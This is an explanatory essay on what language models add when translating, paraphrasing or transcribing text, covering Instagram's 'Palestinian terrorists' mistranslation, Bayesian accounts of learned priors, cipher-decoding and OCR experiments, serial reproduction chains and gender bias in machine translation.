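# What language models add when asked to translate, paraphrase or transcribe, and what it shows about them

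## Tasks with a source text, and what counts as an addition

People often ask large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to translate a letter, shorten a report, correct the grammar of an email or transcribe a recording. The output should convey what the source does, but sometimes it adds something. A translation may specify a gender that the original left open, or an edited essay may include a new compliment to its author. Anyone can find such additions by comparing the output with the source, and some researchers treat them as evidence of what the model has learned to treat as likely or how it tends to behave. It is less clear that this interpretation is sound, or that additions are better evidence than the answers a model gives when asked directly for its opinion.

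### The Instagram case

In October 2023 a TikTok user called ytkingkhan tested a fault that a friend had noticed in Instagram's translations. His profile contained the English word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God". When he pressed "See translation", Instagram returned "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom," according to 404 Media, the technology news site that first reported the case. Nothing in the profile mentioned terrorists, fighting or freedom. When he left only the Arabic phrase, the translation was "Thank God". After he posted about the fault, Instagram began translating the full profile as "Palestinian terrorists", the flag and "Praise be to Allah". He guessed from the timestamps on his posts that the fault lasted about three hours, the news site Futurism reported.

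Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised at once and said it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations". It blamed a bug in automatic translation, according to Taylor (2023) in the Guardian report *Instagram apologises for adding ‘terrorist’ to some Palestinian user profiles*. Meta did not say what the bug was, and six days later it still had not, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. By then, people had begun to suggest their own explanations, including a disgruntled employee and state interference.

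Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested a less dramatic explanation to the same reporter. Models that handle many languages are trained mostly on English text, much of it scraped from the internet, where people have for years called Palestinians and other Arabs terrorists. A system that had learned this pattern might reproduce it when "Palestinian" appeared next to Arabic script. Nicholas argued that the association must have come from the training data, since no word in the profile expressed it.

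The user's own test partly fits that account. The system translated the Arabic phrase correctly when it appeared alone, and the error appeared only with the rest of the profile. But he had removed the word and the flag together, so the test does not show which of them mattered, and the result would have been the same if somebody had tampered with the system's handling of "Palestinian". Nicholas left open whether this was a one-off or a sign of systematic bias and, if it was bias, whether it was in the English or the Arabic data.

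Outsiders could not settle the matter because they did not know which system had produced the translation. Meta had publicised two translation models, NLLB-200 in 2022 and SeamlessM4T in August 2023, but it would not tell 404 Media how the error had happened, and the site could not confirm that Instagram used SeamlessM4T. In December 2023 the US senator Elizabeth Warren raised the translation in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Office of Elizabeth Warren, *Senator Warren Pushes Meta for Answers on Platform's Suppression of Palestine-related Content*, 2023), but their exchange did not reveal the cause of the error. The Intercept (2024) obtained Meta's six-page reply and found little in it that was specific or new. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024) complained that Meta had provided none of the information needed to understand its treatment of Arabic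 or Palestine-related content.

The system clearly added the insult, but almost everything about the cause is uncertain. Possible causes range from prejudiced training text to a bad line of code. If the training text was at fault, similar insults would probably appear in the system's other translations, while a bad line of code might affect only this string.

### Tasks with a source and tasks without one

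Translating a profile is a faithful-transformation task, meaning a task whose output should carry the content of a given source and nothing else. Paraphrase, summary, copy-editing and transcription are others. An open-ended prompt, such as "What do you think about immigration?" or "Write a story about a nurse", has no source text and no single correct output. Suppose someone had asked a chatbot for a short post about Palestinians in October 2023 and the post had mentioned terrorists. A critic could call that bias, the developer could answer that the post reflected that month's news, and there would be no source text to settle the dispute. If the chatbot had been translating a post instead, they could check whether the original mentioned terrorists.

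An *insertion* is content or tone in the output that neither the source nor the instruction calls for. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, sets a similar standard. In tasks that "transform" text, the model should change only what the user or developer asked it to change. In one example, a developer wants type labels added to a short function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a probable bug: it starts its search from zero, so it returns zero whenever every number in the list is positive. If the developer has asked for only the modified code, the model should leave the bug alone and not comment on it, and fixing it counts as a violation. In a chat with a person, the model should still leave the bug in, but it may point it out. Whether a remark counts as an insertion therefore depends on the instruction.

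*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, likewise says that a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want substantive changes to its content. It also warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the ideals it describes, so text that Claude adds does not necessarily reflect anything Anthropic intended.

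Some of these tasks leave the model much more choice than others. Transcription leaves almost none. A translator has to rephrase every sentence, and someone writing a summary has to leave out most of the source and judge what to keep, which the source itself doesn't determine. An extra sentence in a transcript is therefore much easier to identify as an addition than a slant in a summary.

### Five kinds of departure

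The outputs of these tasks can depart from their sources in several ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Departure | Source and task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "My friend is a doctor", for translation into Spanish | "Mi amigo es médico" (the friend is now a man) |
| Free addition | "Grandmother sold the house in May", for paraphrase | "In May, Grandmother made the brave decision to sell the house" |
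| Softening | "Your plan is idiotic", for translation into French | "Votre plan pose quelques problèmes" ("Your plan has some problems") |
| Omission | "The clinic opens at nine, except on Mondays", for copy-editing | "The clinic opens at nine" |
| Refusal | A threatening letter that a tenant has received and wants translated | "I can't help with threatening content" |

A forced choice is an insertion that the output language requires. Ordinary Spanish has *amigo* for a male friend and *amiga* for a female one, so the model had to add a sex, and the only thing to explain is why it chose that one. The word "brave" in the paraphrase is a free addition, an insertion that nothing in the source, the instruction or the output language required, so one can also ask why the model added anything at all. Softening replaces harsh or explicit wording with milder wording, but it counts as an insertion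 because it adds a tone that nobody requested.

Omissions and refusals are relevant here only when the model adds something along with them. A missing clause can result from something like a length limit or a simple mistake, and it leaves no new wording to examine. A bare refusal leaves no translation to compare with the tenant's letter. But if the model declines to translate the letter and then recommends respectful communication, or replaces an insult with a compliment, the recommendation or compliment counts as an insertion like any other.

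### How a model comes to write a word

A language model writes text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, based on the instruction, the source and the output so far. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the output and runs the calculation again.

Suppose Instagram's system worked this way. After it writes "Palestinian", the next word depends partly on the source, which contains a flag and a phrase of praise, and partly on the words that tended to follow "Palestinian" in its training text. If the source's influence is weak and the learned pattern is strong, the system can add a word that the source never contained. The basic procedure has no separate step that checks the finished sentence against the original. Newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer can make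 such a check, though they produce the reasoning piece by piece in the same way.

The probabilities come from training, which for chat assistants has two main stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles and web forum conversations. This stage takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting "base model" is good at continuing text of every kind, including offensive text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as the developer wants. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they don't. At Anthropic, where Marks and colleagues work, this means reinforcing helpful,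 accurate and thoughtful responses and making inaccurate or harmful ones less likely.

This gives a first guess about where an insertion comes from. "Terrorists" looks like a leftover of pretraining, since it is hard to imagine a developer rewarding it. A compliment or a word of caution looks more like a result of post-training, because the people who rate outputs may well prefer kind and careful answers. The guess can easily be wrong. Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. If so, habits from the pretraining text can survive post-training. They cite Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the question of why humans crave sugar, which referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", though the model has neither. They are unsure how complete this picture is. Dedicated translation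 systems learn from pairs of matching sentences in two languages, so they can also learn errors directly from badly matched pairs.

Two terms help distinguish the possible conclusions. A *learned prior* is the probability a model assigns to an output before taking the particular source into account. Someone on a bad phone line who hears "I'd love a cup of", followed by a crackle, will fill in "tea", because that is what people usually say. If the caller in fact said "soup", the mistake is evidence of what the listener expected, not evidence about the caller. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations. We call people short-tempered after seeing them lose their temper at work, at home and in traffic, rather than after one slammed door.

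The listener who guessed "tea" doesn't necessarily tend to urge tea on people. Similarly, Instagram's system may have rated "terrorists" as likely to appear with "Palestinian" in one odd string of English, emoji and Arabic, and still have translated ordinary sentences about Palestinians without a slur. It could just as well have added slurs whenever it translated text about Palestinians. One profile, tried a few times before Meta fixed the fault, isn't enough evidence to tell which was true.

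### Additions by human translators

Human translators add things too, and often they are right to. Translation scholars call it *explicitation* when a translator states something the original left implicit. If a character in a British novel "voted Leave", a translator might write in Japanese that she voted for Britain to leave the European Union. Neither the author nor the publisher asked for the extra words, but many readers would not understand the phrase without them.

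The debate among scholars over what such additions reveal about translators is a useful precedent. Much of it concerns connectives, words such as "therefore" and "however" that spell out how one sentence relates to another. Translators often insert them where the original has none. Part of the literature, following what is known as Blum-Kulka's Explicitation Hypothesis, attributed this to a universal strategy of making texts more explicit, whatever the languages. *When and why do translators add connectives?* (Becher, 2011) counted the connectives that translators had added or dropped in business texts translated in both directions between English and German, and examined the context of each one. The vast majority of the changes followed from known differences between the two languages in grammar, vocabulary and communicative norms, so Becher concluded that there was no need to assume a universal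 strategy.

People saw additions in translations and inferred that translators generally tend to add things, but in these texts the pair of languages explained most of the additions. Inferring a model's disposition from what it inserts is the same kind of reasoning and carries the same risk.

Calling an addition "unrequested" requires something to compare it with. One option is what a competent human would write given the same source and instruction. That person might well explain "Leave" but would never write "terrorists". This comparison shows whether an addition is out of place, but not what caused it. To investigate the cause, we can change one detail of the source and run the same model again. While the Instagram fault lasted, for example, someone could have put "Jordanian" and a Jordanian flag in the profile, then "Norwegian" and a Norwegian flag, and learned a good deal about what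 triggered the insult.

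## Why an addition might reveal what a model has learned to expect

The argument that an addition reveals a learned prior has three premises. First, the source determines what a correct output can contain. Second, a model's errors tend toward wording to which it assigns high probability. Third, the probabilities it assigns in this task reflect what it learned in general. If all three are true, a translation that adds "terrorists" to a profile shows that training had made the word likely there, just as "tea" showed what the listener on the bad phone line expected to hear. Experiments support the second premise fairly well, but the third is much less certain.

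### How the source and the prior combine

The rot-13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so every coded sentence has exactly one correct decoding. A sentence can have many correct translations, but the argument only requires that we can rule out some wordings. For example, no correct translation of the Instagram profile contains "terrorists". The source text gives the least guidance when the target language forces a choice, such as the one between *amigo* and *amiga*.

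Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, describes how the source and the learned prior should combine:

P(output | source) ∝ P(source | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of an output given this source, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(source | output) is how probable the source would be if that output were right, so it measures how well the two fit. P(output) is the learned prior. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to predict the mistakes of language models. If a model judged the fit perfectly, only one decoding of a rot-13 sentence would have any probability, and the prior would make no difference. Real models judge the fit imperfectly, so several decodings remain possible and the prior helps to decide between them. The paper claims only that a model should behave roughly as if it computed the two terms separately,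 not that it actually does.

One of their coded sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's prior favours "own" over "owl" by 20 to 1, and that the coded letters favour "owl" by 100 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 20 to 100, or one wrong answer for every five right ones, so "own" appears in 1 case in 6. If a better model reads the letters well enough to favour "owl" by 10,000 to 1, the odds become 20 to 10,000. The error then appears in only about 1 case in 500, even though the prior is just as strong.

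In a forced choice, the source favours neither option, so the ratio stays at 20 to 1 however well the model reads, and the likelier wording appears 20 times in 21. As models get better at reading their sources, free additions should become rarer, but forced choices should persist. Gender is the clearest example of a forced choice.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell used this fact to measure priors directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026). They gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted them. Random strings contain no evidence for any answer, yet each model clearly favoured some answers, and these differed between models. Gemma 3 4B put most of its probability around a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three. They then turned to multiple-choice questions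 about people in which the text doesn't settle the answer, and estimated how much probability each model gave to the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer and "unknown". A translator into Spanish usually has no convenient equivalent of "unknown", which is partly why forced choices are revealing.

This arithmetic assumes that the model picks outputs in proportion to their probability. If the software always takes the most likely output instead, "own" never appears when the odds against it are 100 to 1, and a forced choice comes out the same way every time, even if the prior is only 51 to 49. Anyone who uses output counts from such a system to measure the strength of the prior will greatly overestimate it.

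The other complication concerns free additions that a strong model makes to a perfectly clear text, many of which misreading can't explain. A model also has to learn what belongs in a good response. If post-training rewarded compliments, the model may have learned to include one when asked to "edit this essay", and reading the essay better won't remove it. Similarly, *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) reports that language models asked to correct machine-read historical text sometimes added explanatory commentary, despite careful prompts. The commentary is still evidence of what training made likely, but of how the model responds to a request rather than what it expects historical documents to contain.

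### Errors on tasks with one right answer

To test whether probability affects tasks in which it should be irrelevant, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rot-13 messages that decoded to sentences of varying probability. They took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made these less probable by swapping in unlikely words of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then very improbable by shuffling the words ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The decoding rule is the same in each case, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it wasn't. The effect also appeared in counting. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis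 for Large Language Models* that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, and 17% of the time when it was 29. They presume this is because people write "30" more often.

These gaps show that improbable answers are harder, but a model could fail on them by writing anything at all. Another experiment is more useful here because the specific wrong answer is predictable. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences to a similar-looking but implausible one, then encoded the sentences in rot-13. When decoding them, both models wrote the original, plausible word more often than the implausible one that was actually there. They changed "chanted" to "changed" in "Their names were chanted for security reasons", and "otters" to "others" in a plan to "collaborate with otters".

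Some of GPT-4's other errors are harder to use as evidence. On rot-10, a cipher much rarer online than rot-13, GPT-4's answers were on average 68 single-character edits away from the correct ones, compared with about 3 for rot-13. Many of the rot-10 answers were famous sayings, and a sentence about a university professor came out as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The formula predicts this, since a model that cannot interpret the source can rely only on its prior, but the output then shows little except that the soliloquy is famous.

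In other cases the extra words came from the instructions. For example, "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" became "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so the general prior can't explain the change. The prompt included text about ciphers and decoding, which made related words likely. When a translation contains a strange word, it is worth checking the prompt before drawing conclusions about the training data.

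In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable, and it tended to spend more of its hidden reasoning on the improbable ones. They suggest two reasons why probability still affects the model. The reasoning is itself generated text, so it leans toward likely wording as any other output does. And if the model weighs several candidate decodings, it may prefer the more ordinary one because it looks more plausible, which would mean it partly checks its answer against what it has learned to expect.

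OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so the percentages don't show what current systems can decode. Later tests with ciphers and copying are less direct. *CipherBank* (2025) found that all the models it tested made many errors in decoding names under two of its ciphers. A general sense of likely English helps little with names, which might explain the errors, but the paper attributes them to weak symbolic reasoning. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) used what may be the simplest faithful-transformation task. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus had to copy strings of 1,000 letters, all *a* or *b*, in which a short pattern repeated but random letters had been flipped. The models struggled, as the title indicates, but this supports the second premise only where the errors restore the pattern. Gemini also ran with its reasoning set to low, and Qwen with it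 switched off.

The best recent evidence comes from transcribing images. Older optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies the shapes on a page and turns them into letters. Vision-language models, which combine an image reader with a language model, can also use predictions about which words are likely. To test which a model is relying on, researchers alter the words into nonsense before making the image. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) explains that a model that reads the page will transcribe the nonsense, while one that relies on its knowledge of the language will "repair" it into real words.

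*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) sorted the errors models made on altered words. If a model wrote the original word, which wasn't in the image, the word must have come from the model's expectations. An answer only a letter or two away from the altered word could be an ordinary slip. Traditional OCR never restored the original. Most of the vision-language models did so for a substantial fraction of the altered words, and the general-purpose ones did it more than those built for OCR. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, found the same tendency with edited photographs of signs. For example, a sign that read "MMOTEL" was read as "MOTEL".

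Comparing different systems can mislead, because they differ in much more than their knowledge of language. *LinguDistill* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It further trained a small vision-language model to recover the language skills of its text-only parent. On 50 items with meaningless text, the version with the stronger language prior failed 11 times, once reading "PEAEC" as "peace", and the ordinary version failed 4 times. The sample is small, but the change went in the predicted direction.

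Liu and colleagues changed the other part of the formula, strengthening the influence of the source. In the models they studied, processing layers that attended less to the part of the image with the writing were more prone to these errors. When they mixed the signal from the layer that attended most to the writing into the final layer, Qwen2.5-VL's score on a benchmark full of numbers, fragments and rare words rose from 48.3 to 53.8. People scored 96.8, so most of the gap remained, and some of it must be due to blurred or half-hidden text rather than to the prior.

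A model is often right to rely on its prior. In the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026), language models helped most when the machine-read text was full of errors and risked making it worse when it was nearly clean. The same expectation that leads a model to correct a garbled word can also lead it to change a correct but unusual one.

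### Retelling a text until the source is gone

A single output reflects both the source and the prior. One way to separate their influences is to use each output as the next source until nothing of the original is left. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced this method, *serial reproduction*, in 1932. As in the children's game of Telephone, each person passes on what they took the message to be, and small changes build up.

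Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, ran a large online game of Telephone to find out what English speakers expect other people to say. Their example is a listener who hears "I bought a bear at the farmers' market". The sound fits "bear" perfectly and "pear" slightly less well, with likelihoods of, say, 1 and 0.8. But people buy pears at markets, so the prior is 0.1 for "bear" and 0.9 for "pear". Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.1 for "bear" and 0.72 for "pear", so the listener should be 88% sure the word was "pear".

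Now suppose a row of such listeners passes the word along, each mishearing one word in five and then guessing in proportion to the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. If the first speaker says "bear", the first listener passes on "bear" about 25% of the time, the second about 13%, and the third about 10%. The rate then stays at about 10%, which matches the probability of 0.1 that the listeners gave "bear" at the start. The row would end up at the same 10% if the first speaker said "pear".

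In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that this happens in general, for what psychologists call *iterated learning*. Each learner sees some data *d*, chooses a hypothesis *h* about what produced the data, and uses *h* to produce new data for the next learner. If the hypotheses at some point in the chain follow the prior P(*h*), the chance that the next learner chooses a particular hypothesis *h′* is

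Σ P(*h′* | *d*) P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *h′*) P(*h′*) = P(*h′*),

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data add up to 1. So once the chain has reached the prior it stays there, and a chain that can get from any hypothesis to any other will reach it eventually.

The proof assumes that every learner has the same prior and the same idea of how hypotheses produce data. It also assumes that each learner chooses a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability, rather than always choosing the most probable one. The data must also lose some information at each step, because a chain of perfect transcriptions would keep returning the first text and reveal nothing about the learners' expectations.

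Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, applied the idea to BERT, an early Google model that learned to fill in blanked-out words. They started with a sentence, blanked out one word at random, let BERT fill the gap, and repeated this many thousands of times. In one chain "food was running short" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out". They threw away the early part of each chain and collected 5,000 widely spaced sentences from the rest.

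BERT is a good test of the method because its training text, Wikipedia and a collection of books, is known. Word frequency rankings in the 5,000 sentences and in the training text had a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.48 for another way of sampling from BERT. The sentences also had roughly the right mix of parts of speech, though with slightly too many nouns and somewhat simpler structures. Human readers rated the short ones about 10 points out of 100 less natural than sentences from Wikipedia. In one, a woman grew up "with three sisters and ten sisters". The chains therefore recovered much of what BERT had learned from its training, including what it had learned imperfectly.

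In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried chains on GPT-4. In one task, they gave it the current age of a random man and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity they tested. For lifespans, film earnings, baking times and several other quantities, the most common final answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. For the reigns of pharaohs, the distributions of answers differed in overall shape. People overestimate these reigns by assuming modern lifespans, and GPT-4 was more accurate.

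GPT-4 was given the outcome of 10 coin tosses and predicted how many of 100 further tosses would be heads. The program then used that share as the probability of heads when simulating the next 10 tosses. Oddly, the chains drifted to the extremes, as if GPT-4 expected coins to land almost always heads or almost always tails. Zhu and Griffiths noted that people had produced the same pattern in earlier studies.

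*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a more mundane explanation. If a model has no expectation about coins and simply repeats the share of heads it has seen, 7 heads in 10 becomes a prediction of 70 in 100. Successive rounds of 10 simulated tosses, each based on the latest prediction, might give 8 heads, then 9, then 7, but eventually a round will give 10 or 0. After 10 heads in 10, the model predicts 100 in 100, so every later toss lands heads. Every chain therefore ends at an extreme, whatever the model expects of coins. Cui and Yu call this result a "false prior". Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, an average of 50%, so a model that merely repeated the share would also have produced two roughly equal peaks.

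A model's prior shouldn't depend on where the chain begins, so Cui and Yu varied the starting point. GPT-4o-mini's final answers depended on the start, almost exactly as the mechanical explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same answers from every start. Both Claude models settled around 50% heads, a sensible expectation for a coin. GPT-4o was also consistent, but its answers were nearly all 100% heads. It never predicted zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at 100%. Consistency is therefore necessary but not enough to show a prior. On life expectancy, every model gave reasonable answers that didn't depend on the start.

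The objection seriously weakens the coin result but leaves the lifespan result mostly intact. It also applies well beyond coins. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that the convergence theorem carries over to language models, but only if they learn from their prompts in an approximately Bayesian way. When a model repeatedly paraphrases its own paraphrases, the final text may reflect the model's prior or just the point where a nearly deterministic procedure happened to get stuck.

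### Whether there is one prior or many

The formula has a single term for the prior, P(output), as if a model had one set of expectations for everything. In practice a model always has a prompt, and it may have learned separate expectations for translations, subtitles and court papers. Subtitles are short and chatty, while court papers use "the defendant" where a friend would say "Dave". If the model adds "the defendant" while translating a witness statement, it may have learned only how translated witness statements usually look, and the addition is not evidence of how it would describe Dave in a story.

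Two studies of historical documents show how specific such expectations can be. *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025) had a model transcribe Estonian-German dictionaries from the 17th and 18th centuries, and it kept modernising the spelling despite explicit instructions not to. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) found the opposite with 18th-century Russian books. The models added archaic letters that Peter the Great's reforms had already abolished, and GPT-4o did so in 59% of the files. They seem to have expected an old Russian book to look older than it was. The two studies differ in languages and materials, so the comparison is rough, but a general preference for modern spelling can't explain both results.

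The language of the source can matter too. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) compared systems on historical documents from Uruguay. The OCR model Surya corrected fewer Spanish misspellings than the other vision-language models, possibly because it is biased toward English. Making fewer corrections may therefore reflect weaker knowledge of Spanish spelling rather than greater faithfulness to the source. Corrections were also inconsistent within Spanish. Qwen 3.6 fixed "avejas", a misspelling of the word for bees, but left "permamentes" unchanged.

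A model's expectations also vary with the topic. Cheng and colleagues had to estimate a separate prior for each topic in their questions about people. Gemma 3 4B gave "unknown" most of the probability on questions about religion but little on questions about disability, where it split the rest between the stereotyped answer and its opposite. A single level of prejudice or caution would therefore be a misleading description of this model.

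There is some evidence, though, that an expectation revealed this way carries over to new questions. Zhu and Griffiths also used chains to find out how strong GPT-4 expected causes to be, with a story about proteins that switch genes on. They repeated this with four other stories, including one about machines that detect a special kind of pencil lead, and each time the result resembled what people expect. They then asked GPT-4 new questions about genes and tested whether the prior from the chains could predict its answers. It did slightly better than assuming no prior. For causes that switch a gene on, the correlation between prediction and answer rose from 0.85 to 0.86. For causes that switch it off, it rose from 0.72 to 0.79, although by another measure the prediction was slightly worse. The gain was small, and the new questions closely resembled the original ones.

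A single addition is still informative, but it is evidence only of the model's learned expectations for that kind of text and task. Any broader claim needs the same addition to appear in other kinds of text or task.

Even a general expectation may be about what other people write. Meylan and colleagues point out that recording a person's free speech may not reveal what that person expects to hear from others. Equally, what a person expects to hear may not reveal what they would say. A model trained on millions of angry forum posts may well learn to expect an insult in the next one. When it translates such a post, it is predicting someone else's words, so an insult it adds is weak evidence that it would insult anyone in its own words.

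## Gender the source leaves open

The Turkish sentence *o bir doktor* says that somebody is a doctor without indicating whether the doctor is a man or a woman. The pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", and *doktor* has no gender either. An English translation needs a subject, usually "he" or "she". Translating from Persian or Finnish raises the same problem. English can avoid the choice, for example with singular "they", so a model that writes "he" has specified a gender when the grammar didn't require it.

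Gender is harder to leave open in Spanish. Basque has no grammatical gender, and *erizaina* just means "the nurse", but in Spanish the nurse is *el enfermero* or *la enfermera*. A model that writes from left to right has to choose at the article, and the noun and any adjectives must then match, so a tired nurse is *cansado* or *cansada*. The model has already processed the whole Basque sentence, so the job can influence the choice, but the sentence contains no evidence for *el* over *la*. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the choice depends only on the learned prior.

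The Basque is compatible with both Spanish versions, so neither is a mistranslation, and only a pattern across many sentences can be evidence of a bias. But when the source states the gender, as in "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", translating the mechanic as the masculine *el mecánico* is an error of fidelity. The same expectation about mechanics could explain both results, but in the second case it had to outweigh evidence in the source.

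### From Google Translate to GPT-5

In April 2018, Prates, Avelar and Lamb used Google Translate to translate simple sentences about 1,019 occupations into English from 12 languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Basque (*Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, 2018). On average, 58.9% of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one. They could not identify a pronoun in the rest. Women held about 41% of these jobs, according to the US labour statistics they used for comparison.

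Pronoun choice depended on the job and at least as much on the source language, so no single figure could describe the bias even within one product. Male pronouns appeared in 71.6% of translations about science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs and in 49.6% of those about healthcare jobs. For the same list of occupations, about 34% of the translations from Finnish had a female pronoun, compared with none of those from Japanese.

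The standard test since then has been WinoMT, which *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019) introduced. It has 3,888 English sentences about people in various occupations, with pronouns that reveal their gender. The set is balanced between men and women, and between people whose gender fits the stereotype for their job and people whose gender doesn't. A program finds the occupation in the translation and checks whether its gender is right. WinoMT therefore measures how often a system overrides a gender given in the source, rather than what it does when the source doesn't specify one.

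In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" and "them", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." They call the share of masculine and feminine forms in the translations *Prior Bias*, excluding translations in which the evaluation program detects no gender. For the original sentences, they also used a stricter score from *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), which gives credit only if the model translates the occupation correctly in both of two sentences that differ only in "he" or "she".

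They compared three models of the same size, translating from English into Italian. Llama 2 is Meta's general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages, including some matched translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, on translation tasks.

| Model | Masculine when the source is silent | Correct when the source says "he" | Correct when the source says "she" | Correct for both versions |
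|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |

A system that always wrote the masculine would get half of a balanced test right, and Llama 2's overall score was 48.9%. The extra translation data made almost no difference to the results. Instruction tuning improved them, though part of the gain came with lower accuracy on sentences about men. Post-training on the task can therefore weaken the masculine default, so the default is not simply a fixed result of pretraining. Newer designs don't necessarily do better. mBART, an older model built for translation, translated both versions of the sentence correctly 38.5% of the time.

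Manna and colleagues also looked at attention, which controls how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. In one part of the network, the weight on "she" while the model wrote the occupation was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came with the extra translation data, but the output improved only after instruction tuning. This evidence is correlational, as they point out, but it suggests that a model can give a pronoun more weight internally and still write the wrong gender.

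WinoMT's sentences come from templates. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) uses more varied English sentences. A linguist marked by hand the gender of every person mentioned, then the gender that each Italian translation gave them. The paper calls it a "bias" when a translation adds a gender that the source leaves ambiguous, and an "error" when it contradicts a gender that the source makes clear.

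When the source left the gender open and the Italian marked one, TowerInstruct used the masculine in 215 of 250 cases (86%) and mBART in 221 of 250 (88%). The systems differed more in how often they contradicted the source. Among the matched references to women, TowerInstruct made 8 of 112 masculine (7%) and mBART 25 of 113 (22%). The reverse error was rare, with none from TowerInstruct and two from mBART. The ambiguous cases alone would not show that mBART was about three times as likely as TowerInstruct to make a reference to a woman masculine.

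One of the translations shows the risk of reading too much into a single choice. TowerInstruct translated "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice" into Italian with the feminine *asciutta* for "dry" and the masculine *il bravo* for "nice", so the same person changed gender halfway through. The two words did not come from a settled assumption about who was being addressed. The masculine may come entirely from the stock phrase *fare il bravo*.

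*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation into English from Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Many of its 3,950 items mention a man and a woman and then use a pronoun that could refer to either. An example in Turkish is "Sally and Adam are rivals. *O* runs faster." GPT-4, Google Translate and two other systems all wrote "He runs faster," which adds a gender and also identifies Adam as the faster runner.

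In the 1,593 items where a stereotype might influence the choice of pronoun, Google Translate used "he" for 75% and "she" for 19%, while GPT-4 used "he" for 60%, "she" for 22% and "they" for 13%. Where the context determined the pronoun, GPT-4 chose correctly in 89% of items. The version tested dates from June 2023, and GPT-4 had also written most of the test sentences. Further training on examples from the set largely removed the habit in another model, mBART, which went from using a neutral word in under 1% of the stereotype items to 93%, though its general translation quality fell slightly.

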